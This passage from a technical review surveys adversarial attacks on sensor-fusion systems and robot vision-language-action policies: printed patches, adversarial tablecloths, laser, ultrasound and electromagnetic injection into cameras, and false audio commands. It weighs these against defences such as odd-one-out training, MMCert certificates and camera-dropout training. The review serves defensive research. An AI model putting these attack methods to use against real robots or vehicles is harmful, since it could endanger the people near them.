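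The frustum attack does not make the camera and LiDAR disagree. Both sensors show an object's direction, but only the LiDAR measures its distance directly, so the car has no second direct measurement to check that distance against.

Learned fusion adds a further problem, which Cheng and colleagues illustrate with a simplified network. Each fused feature c is a weighted sum of features from the camera, a, and the LiDAR, b:

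c = wa + vb

If an attack changes the camera feature by Δ, the fused feature changes by wΔ, whatever the LiDAR measures. Suppose w is 0.2, v is 0.8 and both features equal 1, so the fused feature c is 1. An attack that raises the camera feature to 6 doubles c to 2, even though the LiDAR feature is unchanged and has four times the weight.

As with a plain average, a small weight reduces the effect of a false value but doesn't cap it. Pixel values have a maximum, so the features must have one too, but the design doesn't specify that maximum or ensure that later layers can tolerate it. Training sets the weights for accuracy on ordinary data, where the sensors rarely disagree by much.

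The simplified network also suggests a defense. The attack has no effect if the fusion step ignores the corrupted feature, but it is hard to know which feature is corrupted.

### Training a network to find the odd one out

A third source could help resolve a disagreement between two others, but only if the fusion rule uses it well. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, tested networks with three inputs, including one that recognised actions in kitchen videos from images, motion and sound. Without an attack, a standard fusion network named the action correctly in 30.2% of clips. An attack on any one input reduced this to zero, even though the other two were intact. The same happened to a network that averaged separate predictions from the three inputs.

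The proposed remedy is odd-one-out training. The network extracts features from each of the three sources separately. An additional network compares these features and estimates the probability that each source is the inconsistent one, as well as the probability that all three are consistent. The fusion step computes four combinations of the features, three that each leave out one source and one that includes them all, and averages them using the four probabilities as weights. If the additional network assigns a probability of 1 to the camera being the inconsistent source, the camera's features drop out of the result.

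During training, the researchers attack one source at a time and teach the additional network to identify the attacked source. They design the attacks against the complete system, including the defence, in both training and testing. They leave the feature extraction networks unchanged, so on KITTI only 3.3% of the parameters need this training.

The method worked best on KITTI, where the three inputs were a camera image, a depth map from LiDAR and a second depth map computed from a pair of cameras. The table gives the average precision for cars.

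| Attacked input | Standard fusion | Odd-one-out training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 93.5% | 90.6% |
| camera image | 14.3% | 85.1% |
| LiDAR depth map | 1.6% | 87.8% |
| stereo depth map | 3.6% | 89.8% |

The additional network identified the attacked input in 93–98% of cases. In the kitchen videos, where the sources share less information, the rate was 73–89%, and accuracy under attack recovered only to 17–22%. The network needs sources that overlap in content, because it can only detect contradictions about things that at least two sources show.

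Yang, Lin and colleagues digitally changed one input and left the other two intact, which may be hard to do physically. On KITTI, a printed patch would probably appear in both the camera image and the images used to compute the stereo depth map. That would corrupt two of the three inputs, and the LiDAR might then seem to be the faulty one.

They limit the method to three or more sources and report no result for two. With only two, the additional network could learn to detect a disagreement, but without a third source to show which was wrong, it would have to recognise a trace of the attack in the features. An attacker who knows the defence could try to avoid leaving one.

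A separate experiment, without odd-one-out training, shows that a third source can limit the damage from an attack. The network classified actions from two to five frames of a video while an attacker altered one frame. When it processed each frame separately and averaged the results (late fusion), the attack reduced accuracy from 72% to 47% with two frames, but only from 73% to 62% with three and from 74% to 67% with five. When it merged the frames at the start, accuracy under attack was 16–23% regardless of the number of frames, because early merging lets the altered frame influence the features computed from the others. Averaging gave no protection in the kitchen videos, though, so late fusion alone is not a reliable defence.

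### Training against attacks on one channel

Adversarial training is a more common defence and does not need a third source, but training only against attacks on the sensor an attacker is likely to reach can make the network less robust to attacks on the other. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) compares image and LiDAR fusion networks trained against attacks on one channel with networks that had no such training. Training against image attacks typically made the network less robust to LiDAR attacks, and training against LiDAR attacks made it less robust to image attacks.

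One plausible reason is that the network learns to rely less on the channel under attack and more on the other. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the training often reduced robustness even on the channel it was meant to protect and lowered accuracy on clean data. Training against attacks on both channels together gave much better results. A designer who expects an attack on one sensor should therefore also train and test against attacks on the other.

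Such training can greatly reduce accuracy on clean examples. Yang, Lin and colleagues adversarially trained a complete network to classify sentiment from video, sound and text. It classified 61% of clean examples correctly, compared with 82% for odd-one-out training, while its accuracy under attack was less than four percentage points higher.

### MMCert: a proof for a limited number of pixels

Neither kind of training guarantees that a cleverer attack would fail. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) provides a certificate, a proof that covers every attack that changes no more than a stated number of pixels in each input, even if the attacker alters both inputs at once. The method counts votes from random samples of the data rather than from the sensors, so it does not require deciding which sensor to trust.

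In their main driving test, the network labels each pixel of a road scene as free road or not. It receives a colour image and a depth image, each with 375 by 1,242 pixels, or 465,750 in all. MMCert works as follows:

1. It randomly keeps 9,000 pixels of the colour image and 1,000 of the depth image and discards the rest.
2. The network labels the scene from these pixels alone. The researchers train it on similarly thinned images so that it can do this.
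3. The program repeats both steps 100 times with new random selections.
4. For each pixel of the scene, the label with the most votes wins.

An attack can change a vote only if the random selection includes at least one altered pixel. Let q be the probability that a selection includes none. For r₁ altered pixels in the colour image and r₂ in the depth image, it is approximately

q = (1 − 9,000/465,750)^r₁ × (1 − 1,000/465,750)^r₂

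The attacker can therefore influence at most a share 1 − q of the votes. In the worst case, all of these votes move from the winning label to the runner-up, so the lead shrinks by 2(1 − q). The result cannot change if the original lead was at least that large. If q is 0.9 and "road" leads by 85% to 15%, the attacker can narrow this to 75% to 25%, but "road" still wins.

The program estimates the true shares from 100 selections, so it uses cautious statistical limits for them. The chance that it wrongly certifies even one pixel of a scene is at most one in a thousand.

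Wang and colleagues compared MMCert with randomized ablation, an earlier method that they extended to two inputs by sampling from the pooled data. MMCert gave stronger guarantees on the road scenes for every attack budget tested. They also tested both methods on recognising emotions from short videos, each with 108 image frames and 79,380 audio samples. If an attacker could alter eight frames and eight audio samples, MMCert guaranteed the correct answer for more than 40% of the videos and randomized ablation for none. With ten of each, MMCert's figure also fell to zero.

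The number of pixels kept from each input determines how the protection is divided between the inputs. Wang and colleagues advise keeping fewer pixels from the input that the attacker can alter more, as long as this doesn't reduce accuracy when there is no attack. With the settings above, the formula could allow for about 320 altered pixels if all were in the depth image, but only 35 if all were in the colour image.

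If the attacker alters the same number of pixels in both, the limit is 31 in each, even when every vote agrees. Beyond that, q falls below one half and the attacker could in principle overturn the result. The statistical caution lowers the limit further. Thirty-one pixels are less than 0.01% of the image. In one of their tests, Cheng and colleagues used a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, or 2,500.

The budget is this small partly because MMCert lets the attacker choose pixels anywhere in the image. A printed patch covers one connected area, and certificates that mask parts of the image to certify robot actions use this restriction.

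## Physical attacks on vision-language-action policies with several cameras

A robot arm with a scene camera and a wrist camera has less varied sensing than a car with a camera, LiDAR and radar. Both cameras record colour images of the same table, and in OpenVLA-OFT the same encoder processes both. The wrist camera could still help, because it views the task from a different place and moves with the arm. Most measurements of how much it helps come from simulated LIBERO tasks.

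### Patches designed on a one-camera policy

Early patch attacks targeted OpenVLA, which receives only a scene image. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) put a small, colourful patch in the camera's view. In simulation, the patch could make every attempt at a suite of tasks fail, and on a real robot it raised the failure rate by 43%. The attacker had complete knowledge of the model and of the robot's whole run. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, the attacker saw only the first 40 frames of a run and then left the patch unchanged, yet 72–90% of episodes failed, depending on the LIBERO suite.

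An attacker may not need access to the robot's model. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed a single patch using OpenVLA and tested it on other policies. It cut the success rate of a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four LIBERO suites from 98% to 6%, and that of versions trained on one suite each from 97% to 43.5%. π0's success rate fell only from 92% to 86%.

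OpenVLA-OFT and π0 both receive a wrist image and joint readings, so the number of sensors cannot explain this difference. A more likely cause is that OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained OpenVLA, while π0 has a different network and training data. Adding a wrist camera to an existing model may therefore leave much of its weakness in place.

### A separate patch for each camera

*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* contains one of the first tests on policies with two cameras. Its attack, EDPA, needs access to a model's encoders but not to the rest of the network. The researchers designed patches for each of three models. For the two with a wrist camera, they put a separate patch in each view. Every patch was 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image.

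The table gives the average failure rate over the four LIBERO suites. The last column gives the share of each model's normally successful episodes that the attack caused to fail.

| Model | Cameras | No patch | Random patch | EDPA patch | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 1 | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2 | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% | 64% |
| π0 | 2 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% | 37% |

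The paper reports that failure rates for the two-camera models rose by 62.0% and 31.4%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, failures rose about 23-fold for OpenVLA-OFT and threefold for π0. Comparing the increases also makes OpenVLA look better than it should, because it already failed a quarter of the time and its failure rate could rise by at most 75 points.

Xu, Koh and their co-authors suggest from these results that policies with several views may be more robust, possibly because of the additional visual information. But they note that the three models differ in more than their cameras. The models also have different training data and produce their movements in different ways. To isolate the camera's effect, researchers would have to train the same model with and without it.

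The test also put a patch in both views, so it doesn't measure how well an intact camera compensates for a corrupted one. The EDPA paper offers another explanation for the differences. Its patches tended to look like robot arms, which suggests that the encoders had become too sensitive to the arm's appearance. Scene cameras show the arm in almost every training image. π0 was trained with wrist images from the start, while OpenVLA-OFT only received them during retraining. If this explanation is right, the wrist camera helped by making the training images more varied, and would not necessarily compensate for a corrupted scene camera while the robot is working.

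Separate patches are also hard to reproduce with a printed sheet, because a sheet on the table changes size, angle and position in the wrist image as the arm moves. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) reports that such changes weaken flat patches. This gives a moving camera some protection, but the same paper presents a three-dimensional object that still draws policies with wrist cameras towards itself. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) also reports attacks with specially designed objects, in simulation and in the real world.

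### One patch that both cameras see

*One Patch, Many Policies* deals with the changing view by showing both cameras the same patch at a fixed place on the table. The researchers designed two versions of the patch using information from only one policy, FastWAM, and tested both on FastWAM and four other policies. Three of the five policies are world action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change.

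The table gives average success over the four LIBERO suites with the patch beneath an object that the robot must handle.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 35.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 41.8% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 41.3% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3% | 26.0% |

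π0 lost a smaller share of its normal successes than OpenVLA-OFT in the EDPA test (37% versus 64%), but a larger share with the first version of this patch (74% versus 49%). A good result against one kind of patch is therefore weak evidence that a policy's cameras protect it in general.

The effect depends heavily on where the patch lies. π0 succeeded in 24% of episodes when the first version of the patch lay beneath the object, and in 50–77% when it lay elsewhere on the table. The averages also combine very different results across tasks. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 79% of the Spatial tasks but only 12% of the Long tasks, which the researchers had used to design the patch.

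In six tasks with two objects to move, the researchers put the patch beneath the second object. Only ten of 300 episodes succeeded with the first version, and seven of 300 with the second. In 87–90% of the failures, the robot had already handled the first object correctly, so it could easily have passed a check at the start of an episode.

The researchers also printed both versions, and each disrupted a real robot's tasks. The main text gives no success rates for this result, so the evidence that the attack works is strong for simulation but much weaker for real robots.

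The experiments do not reveal how much of the damage came through each camera, because both always saw the patch.

### Attacking one view, then both

*RefCloth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated the two cameras' contributions. The attack is a 60 by 40 centimetre patterned tablecloth, designed on OpenVLA-OFT and tested in simulation on π0 and π0.5. The baseline was a plain cloth, since even that can distract a policy. The adversarial pattern reduced average success from 76% to 13% for π0 and from 93% to 49% for π0.5. Random patterns of similar strength reduced it to 56% and 86%, respectively.

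They then ran π0.5 on the Object suite and controlled what each camera saw. In each condition, the policy attempted the same 100 episodes.

| Views that showed the adversarial pattern | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| neither | 98% |
| scene camera only | 88% |
| wrist camera only | 75% |
| both | 34% |

This is the most direct measurement so far of how much a second camera helps. The policy kept most of its performance when only one view showed the pattern, so an intact camera compensated for a corrupted one, even without an explicit rule for comparing them. Most of that protection disappeared when both views showed the pattern.

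The two attacks also did more damage together than independence would predict. Attacking the scene view alone left 90% of the normal successes, and attacking the wrist view alone left 77%. If these effects were independent, about 67% of episodes would have succeeded with both views attacked, but only 34% did. In 38 of the 98 episodes that succeeded with a plain cloth, the policy succeeded under each attack alone but failed under both together. Testing one camera at a time and multiplying the success rates would therefore predict only half the failures that occurred.

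The experiment covers one policy and one suite, and the researchers left printing the cloth to future work. It also doesn't show which camera the policy depends on more, because the cloth filled about a third of the wrist image but only 12% of the scene image. A real cloth in front of both cameras would always correspond to the last row of the table. The middle rows resemble an attack on a single camera, such as light projected onto its lens.

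The defence in *CertVLA* (2026) masks parts of the camera images to certify a robot's actions. It covers a patch that both cameras see if the patch stays within a size limit in each view.

### Lasers, ultrasound and false commands

An attacker can also inject signals into the sensors without changing the scene. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues tested six such attacks on cameras and two on microphones. Lasers overexposed the image or added coloured stripes, and a projector added a false pattern. Electromagnetic interference discoloured bands of the image or joined parts of it wrongly, and ultrasound blurred the image by disturbing the camera's stabiliser. One microphone attack drowned out the user's instruction, and the other added a command not to move.

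The researchers simulated the attacks on LIBERO and then carried them out on a real arm with a scene camera, a wrist camera and a microphone. The table compares the simulated and real results for the VLA models already discussed. For camera attacks, the simulated results are averages over the four LIBERO suites at the strongest of three attack levels. The real arm made ten attempts to move a block.

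| Attack | OpenVLA-OFT, simulated | OpenVLA-OFT, real | π0, simulated | π0, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 97% | 8 of 10 | 94% | 10 of 10 |
| laser blinding | 48% | 0 | 53% | 0 |
| light projection | 93% | 1 | 91% | 1 |
| electromagnetic colour strips | 96% | 0 | 93% | 6 |
| electromagnetic truncation | 66% | 0 | 76% | 0 |
| laser colour strips | 83% | 0 | 76% | 3 |
| ultrasound blur | 45% | 0 | 61% | 1 |
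| instruction drowned out | 62% | 7 | 18% | 0 |
| false command added | 2% | 0 | 78% | 9 |

In simulation, the models with several cameras did far better than OpenVLA, which fell below 6% under four of the six strong camera attacks. Lu, Chen and colleagues credit the additional cameras and, for OpenVLA-OFT, the joint readings. But as in the EDPA test, the models differ in other ways, which weakens the comparison. The paper does not specify whether the simulated attacks altered one camera's image or both, so it is unclear how much redundancy remained.

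The policies did much worse on the real arm. Under the six camera attacks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 1 of 60 attempts and π0 in 11. A variant called π0-fast succeeded in all ten attempts without an attack but in none under attack. The real and simulated results clearly disagree for several attacks, although the researchers describe them as strongly aligned. For example, electromagnetic colour strips barely affected OpenVLA-OFT in simulation but made it fail every time on the real arm.

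Several differences between the two settings could explain this. The researchers had adapted the models to the real arm with only an hour of demonstrations, and they tested a single task. Ten attempts per attack is also a small number. Still, these results are a reason to distrust high scores under simulated signal injection, including those of policies with two cameras.

In simulation, success rates generally fell most on tasks with several steps. Under strong laser blinding, π0 completed 78% of the Object tasks but only 24% of the Long ones. Strong ultrasound blur cut OpenVLA-OFT's success from 98% to 9% on the Object suite, where it has to tell objects apart. On the Spatial suite, the same attack reduced its success only to 91%.

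Losing the spoken instruction did the most damage on the Goal suite, where the same scene can call for different actions. Success rates there fell to 10% for OpenVLA-OFT and 5% for π0. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 98% of the time without any instruction, apparently because the scene was enough to identify the task. The false command hurt OpenVLA-OFT more than π0, stopping it almost completely, which the researchers attribute to the component that strengthens its response to instructions. Extra cameras do not help against a false command because they carry no information about what the user said.

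### How well retraining worked

Lu, Chen and colleagues also retrained the models on a mix of ordinary images and images altered by all six camera attacks at various strengths. Under medium ultrasound blur, OpenVLA-OFT's average success rose from 68% to 97%, and OpenVLA's rose from almost zero to 44%. Performance without an attack fell by no more than about three percentage points for any model.

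The gains were uneven. Under medium electromagnetic truncation, retrained OpenVLA still succeeded only 16% of the time, and on Long tasks under light projection it did slightly worse than before retraining. The reported tests cover only medium attacks in simulation, of the same six types used in training, so they are not evidence that retraining would have protected the real arm.

Retraining also helped against patches, but less. In the EDPA paper, retraining OpenVLA's image encoder on EDPA patches reduced the model's failure rate under attack from 100% to 66%. The paper tested this defence mainly on OpenVLA, which has no second camera, so it is unclear how well the defence works alongside one.

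### Damage that outlasts the patch

Repeated readings over time can outweigh a brief disturbance, as long as the robot can still finish the task when correct images return. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this condition in *Beyond Patch Removal*. They ran OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO with EDPA patches in both views, removed the patches after a set time, and let the same policy continue from wherever the robot had ended up. They measured that time from the point when the patches first caused clearly larger errors than random patches would.

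Wrong movements of any kind can leave a robot in a bad position, so the researchers added three comparisons. In one, the robot saw random patches. In the other two, it saw normal images, but its commands had errors as large as those the adversarial patches caused. The errors took a new random direction with each chunk of actions in one of these two comparisons and kept the same random direction throughout in the other. The table gives the share of Long episodes that still succeeded after the disturbance ended.

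| Length of disturbance | Adversarial patches | Equally large errors, one direction | Equally large errors, changing direction | Random patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| until the first clear effect | 78% | 92% | 97% | 95% |
| 0.4 seconds longer | 71% | 96% | 97% | 93% |
| 0.8 seconds longer | 65% | 95% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 seconds longer | 36% | 87% | 90% | 96% |

After two seconds, the policy recovered in only about a third of the episodes, although its images were normal again. On the Goal suite, recovery fell to 39%. Neither the size of the errors nor their constant direction explains this, because the robot usually recovered when it received equally large errors without the adversarial patches. Wu and colleagues did not identify the cause.

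The robots ran out of time, since each episode has a fixed number of steps, and some might have succeeded with more. They had not done anything irreversible, such as knocking an object off the table. But the tests were purely digital and used a single type of patch, so a real robot that had dropped or broken something could be worse off.

Redundancy over time, such as taking the median of several predictions, can remove a false prediction before the robot acts on it. But a correct estimate of the robot's position doesn't undo a movement it has already made. An attacker who switches off a laser or projector after two seconds could therefore cause a lasting failure, even if every later image is genuine.

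Responding quickly to an attack helps. Wu and colleagues trained the policy to act correctly despite the patches, and switched to the retrained policy during an attack. They tested it on episodes that the original policy could have rescued if the patches had disappeared. On the Long suite, the original policy succeeded in 8% of these episodes with the patches still present. The retrained policy succeeded in 47% when it took control 0.4 seconds after the patches' first clear effect, and in 21% when it took control after two seconds. More conventional adversarial training worked about as well, so the timing mattered more than the training method.

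A runtime defence, such as a cross-check of the images against the joint sensors, is therefore useful only if it detects an attack quickly. π0 normally executes about half a second of movement before it processes new images, which is longer than the shorter delay in this test.

### Depth, touch, LiDAR and driving

All these policies use colour cameras to observe their surroundings. There seem to be no public tests of physical attacks on VLA policies that also receive depth, touch or LiDAR data. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) studies multimodal attacks, but its model receives an image and a written instruction, and the instruction gives no independent information about where an object is. The cameras on the arm in *Phantom Menace* can measure depth, but the tested models use only their colour images.

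A depth or touch sensor might provide independence that a second colour camera lacks, because a printed pattern does not change an object's shape or how it feels to the gripper. However, the experiments on cars show that a network combining data from different types of sensor can still let one corrupted input dominate, and that an altered shape can mislead two types of sensor at once.

Public tests on VLA driving models are also missing. The nearest work concerns vision-language models that interpret road scenes or make driving decisions. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) compares patch attacks on several such systems, and *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a patch made for one also works on another. *PhysPatch* (2025) tested only general-purpose models,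 using single images from 1,000 driving scenes. Single-image tests cannot show whether a car would recover after passing the patch, or whether a second sensor would have kept it on course.

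## Do end-to-end policies keep the protection of redundant sensors?

In the tablecloth experiment, π0.5 still completed most of its tasks when only one of its two cameras saw the adversarial pattern. The policy has no explicit rule for comparing the two views, so any protection from the second camera came from training. No theorem guarantees this kind of protection, and the evidence for how reliable it is comes from experiments that remove or falsify one camera at a time. The results depend heavily on which camera is removed or falsified.

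### Where the proofs stop applying

The theorems on redundant sensors assume readings of one quantity (or readings linked by known equations), known error limits for honest sensors, and a rule that limits how much any one reading can change the result. *Finite-time Guarantees for Byzantine-Resilient Distributed State Estimation with Noisy Measurements* (Su and Shahrampour, 2018) gives an example of such a rule. Several computers estimate the same unknown quantity and exchange their estimates, and some of them may send arbitrary values. Each honest computer combines the messages with a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values before averaging. The honest computers' estimates provably converge on the true value.

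An end-to-end policy has no explicit step for comparing its sensors' estimates. Suppose one camera's image is consistent with a cup 40 centimetres away and the other's with a cup 50 centimetres away. In a modular system, two programs could each output a distance with an error limit, and a fusion rule would detect that the two intervals don't overlap. OpenVLA-OFT maps both images to a movement without outputting either distance. The network may well represent the cup's position internally, but nobody has specified where, in what units or with what error, so there is no interval for a bound to apply to.

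Ordinary training does little to teach a policy the missing rule. The cameras nearly always agree in recorded demonstrations, so a policy that follows only one camera can match the recorded movements about as well as a policy that compares them. In *Robust Bimanual Vision-Language-Action Models via Embarrassingly Simple Modality Masking*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) suspect that a policy trained with every view always visible also picks up accidental correlations between the views and never learns which one to trust for the current movement.

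An arm with two cameras fails the theorems' test for one corrupt camera however its software works, so a modular design would not restore the guarantee by itself. For such a robot, end-to-end training puts a weaker protection in doubt, that an intact camera helps in practice when the other one is wrong.

### The case for learned protection

All the redundant information still reaches the network, and a large network could in principle compute something close to a trimmed mean. Training would have to favor that computation, and including corrupted readings in the training data could make it do so.

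*Deep Learning for Resilient Adversarial Decision Fusion in Byzantine Networks* (2024) shows this happening in a simpler setting, where a network learns to infer a system's true states from a table of sensor reports, some of them Byzantine, without explicit assumptions about which sensors are corrupt or how they behave. The network was more accurate than traditional fusion rules. But every report in the table concerns the same states, so the reports are far easier to compare than two camera images. High accuracy in tests also does not bound the worst case.

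Training can also make robot policies more robust. *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) retrained policies to keep their actions the same when noise, blur or a reworded instruction changed the input but not the task, and to tolerate errors in the actions. Averaged over 17 kinds of disturbance on LIBERO, success rose by 12.6 percentage points for π0 and 10.4 for OpenVLA. OpenVLA has only one camera, so its gain cannot have come from comparing cameras. The result supports training as a general defence but provides little evidence about redundancy.

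The odd-one-out network for cars and kitchen videos is better evidence because it learned to disregard an attacked input. But it had three overlapping sources and a built-in comparison between them, and standard VLA policies have neither.

### Blacking out one camera at a time

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models*, tested how much a trained policy needs each of its cameras. They used a released Cosmos policy, a world action model with a scene camera and a wrist camera. They ran it on tasks from LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO, in which the scene camera had moved from its usual position. They replaced one camera's image for the whole episode and ran 1,200 episodes per condition.

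| Scene camera | Wrist camera | Success |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 80.5% |
| black | intact | 66.6% |
| random noise | intact | 69.7% |
| intact | black | 0.2% |

The policy succeeded in two thirds of the episodes without the scene camera, but in none without the wrist camera. For a public version of π0.5, the same paper reports success rates of 100% without the scene camera and 0% without the wrist camera.

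Huang and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the last row. Success without an input shows that the policy did not need it, but a policy may fail either because it lost information it needed or because the black image was so unlike its training images that it disrupted the policy. In a smaller test with the scene camera in its normal place, the policy succeeded in 140 of 180 episodes without the scene camera and in 37 of 180 without the wrist camera. The asymmetry remains but is less extreme. The main audit probably also understates the value of the scene camera, because moving it had already made its images unfamiliar.

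Retraining largely rules out the possibility that the scene image lacks the information the tasks require. Huang and colleagues trained a version of the same policy on only the scene image and the joint readings, and it completed 93.2% of ordinary LIBERO tasks. With the scene camera moved, it completed only 26.0%, but this was still far above the 0.2% completed by the two-camera policy whose wrist image was black.

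The same group found this with π0.5 as well. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) blanked the wrist image during both training and testing, and the policy reached 91.1% on ordinary LIBERO tasks. The scene camera therefore carries enough information for most of these tasks, and an end-to-end network can learn to use it, but the released two-camera policies had not learned to fall back on it. This is strong evidence that the released policies leave redundancy unused, and it is also a reason to doubt that end-to-end training must destroy redundancy. It doesn't show that a single policy can learn to work with either camera alone, since each retrained policy had only one.

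Giving a policy better information does not always help. In exploratory runs in the π0.5 study, the policy received an extra input, computed by another network, that was meant to stay stable when the scene camera moved. With moved cameras, the policy succeeded 15.3% of the time, about the same as the 16.8% for a policy without the extra input. Its behaviour also hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the extra input between samples or held it constant, so the policy was apparently not using the input's content.

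### A wrist camera that shows the wrong thing

An attacker would usually prefer a false but plausible camera image to a black one, which is easy to recognise as a fault. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of this in *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?*, using Diffusion Policies on seven LIBERO tasks. These policies are end-to-end but much smaller than VLA models. The researchers drew the target object 10 centimetres from its true position in the wrist image, while the scene image showed it correctly.

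Success fell by 33.3 percentage points on average, compared with 56.2 when the wrist image was black. The correct scene view may have reduced the loss, but the loss was still large. These policies have no output for stopping the arm when the cameras disagree. A stated fusion rule could have detected the 10-centimetre disagreement and stopped the arm, although it could not have identified which camera was right.

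In the same study, Jiang and colleagues trained some policies on images in which the two cameras showed the same scene with independently chosen textures and lighting. These policies succeeded in 83.5% of episodes, compared with 82.9% for policies trained on matching views. But when the training images displaced the target in different directions in the two views, success was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they displaced it in the same direction. A designer could probably expose a policy to conflicting appearances during training without harming its normal performance, at least for small policies on tasks like these.

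An unaltered image from the wrong angle can do even more damage than a misplaced object. In *WARP-VLA*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) moved the simulated wrist camera of π0.5 without changing the scene camera. They also tilted the wrist camera by up to 9 degrees in half of the set-ups.

| Wrist camera moved by | π0.5 success on LIBERO |
|---|---|
| 0 cm | 95.2% |
| 2 cm | 90.5% |
| 4 cm | 20.9% |
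| 6 cm | 6.1% |

Sensitivity to unfamiliar viewpoints can explain this collapse, but sensitivity to black images cannot. The scene camera and joint readings were still correct, but they did not prevent the collapse. On a real arm, shifted camera mounts cut success from 78% to an average of 36.7%. Lee and colleagues added a module that converts the features of the shifted image into those the policy expects, which raised success at 6 centimetres to 58.8%. The module corrects the wrist view but does not reduce the policy's dependence on it.

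### Modality entanglement

A policy can also depend on a camera that provides no useful information. Yang, Romeres and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing Which Modality Matters*, call this modality entanglement, meaning that the policy's dependence on a sensor does not match the sensor's importance to the task at that moment.

Yang and colleagues describe two forms of this failure. In the first, which they call nuisance sensitivity, a robot crossing a room needs its head camera, while its wrist cameras point at the floor. Objects placed in the wrist cameras' view can stall the robot, even though the head camera's view hasn't changed. In the second, single-modality insufficiency, a robot reaches into a shelf and a board blocks its head camera. The policy stops or moves erratically, even though the wrist camera still sees the target.

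To measure both, they ran π0.5 on 47 simulated household skills, 36 of manipulation and 11 of navigation, with 20 attempts at each. They corrupted a camera by covering 30–70% of its image with black rectangles, mostly near the centre. Corrupting a camera that could not see the relevant object raised the error in predicted movements by about 13% on manipulation skills and lowered success from 12.5% to 9.4%. When only one informative camera was intact, manipulation success fell to 2.8%. Navigation success fell from 42.3% to 15.5% when only the head camera was intact.

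The drop to 2.8% is hard to interpret because each manipulation skill had two informative cameras, the head camera and one wrist camera, so corrupting all but one camera also removed useful information. Navigation is the cleaner test because the wrist cameras contribute little while the robot drives, but the selection rule only required one of the two to be uninformative. There were also only 11 skills, and the 95% interval for the 42.3% figure runs from 16% to 70%. The increase in movement error is stronger evidence of nuisance sensitivity than the small drop in manipulation success.

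### Training with evidence scores

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose is evidence-gated regularization, a training objective that tells the policy which cameras should matter in each frame. It starts with an evidence score for each camera:

1. A program measures how much of each camera's image the object to be manipulated fills.
2. It adds 0.3 times the area of objects involved in the task, such as the bin that a can should go into, but only for cameras that also see the manipulated object.
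3. It divides every camera's total by the highest one, so that scores run from 0 to 1.

Suppose a can fills 4% of the head camera's image, 3% of the right wrist camera's and 0% of the left wrist camera's, and no bin is in view. The evidence scores E for the three cameras are then 1, 0.75 and 0, respectively.

Training then adds two penalties to the usual one for departing from the demonstration. If a camera's score is below 0.2, the program corrupts that camera alone and penalises any change in the network's output, with weight (0.2 − E)/0.2. For the left wrist camera the weight is 1, so the policy learns to ignore it in this frame. If a score is above 0.5, the program corrupts all the other cameras and again penalises any change, with weight (E − 0.5)/0.5. The weights are 1 for the head camera and 0.5 for the right wrist camera, so the policy learns to act on either one alone. Between 0.2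 and 0.5 neither penalty applies, and both are switched off when no camera sees the object. The complete objective is

L = L_imitation + 0.2 L_invariance + 0.1 L_sufficiency

where L_invariance collects the penalties for uninformative cameras and L_sufficiency those for informative ones. The finished policy needs no evidence scores and runs as fast as before.

The table compares this objective with ordinary training and with random modality dropout, which hides sensors at random during training.

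| Skills and intact cameras | Ordinary π0.5 | Random dropout | Evidence-gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, all | 12.5% | 7.5% | 16.4% |
| Manipulation, all but an uninformative one | 9.4% | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| Manipulation, one informative camera | 2.8% | 2.8% | 6.1% |
| Navigation, all | 42.3% | 40.0% | 40.9% |
| Navigation, head camera only | 15.5% | 15.5% | 37.3% |

Corrupting an uninformative camera no longer reduced manipulation success, but losing an informative one still did. This suggests the policy learned to ignore irrelevant cameras better than it learned to work with a single camera. The navigation gain is large but comes from only four of the 11 skills.

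The gains were larger on a real robot with two arms and three cameras. With unfamiliar objects in a camera's view, success rose from 12 of 40 attempts (30%) to 34 (85%). With one informative camera intact, it rose from 10 to 29. Yang and colleagues also tested a single arm with one camera and two touch sensors, on tasks where only one touch sensor was informative. When they corrupted the other sensors, success rose from 8 of 20 attempts to 18. With a physical distractor, success rose from 11 to 14, a difference that could be due to chance.

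All the policies in the table are versions of π0.5, and changing the training objective reduced the dependence on irrelevant cameras, so the network itself doesn't make that dependence unavoidable.

The evidence score has a serious security limitation because it measures only how well a camera sees the object. A camera with an excellent view of a cup would count as highly informative even if there were an adversarial patch beside the cup. The objective trains the policy to act on such a camera even when the others are unusable. This could make a patch in the best view more effective, but nobody has tested whether it does.

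### Random and targeted dropout

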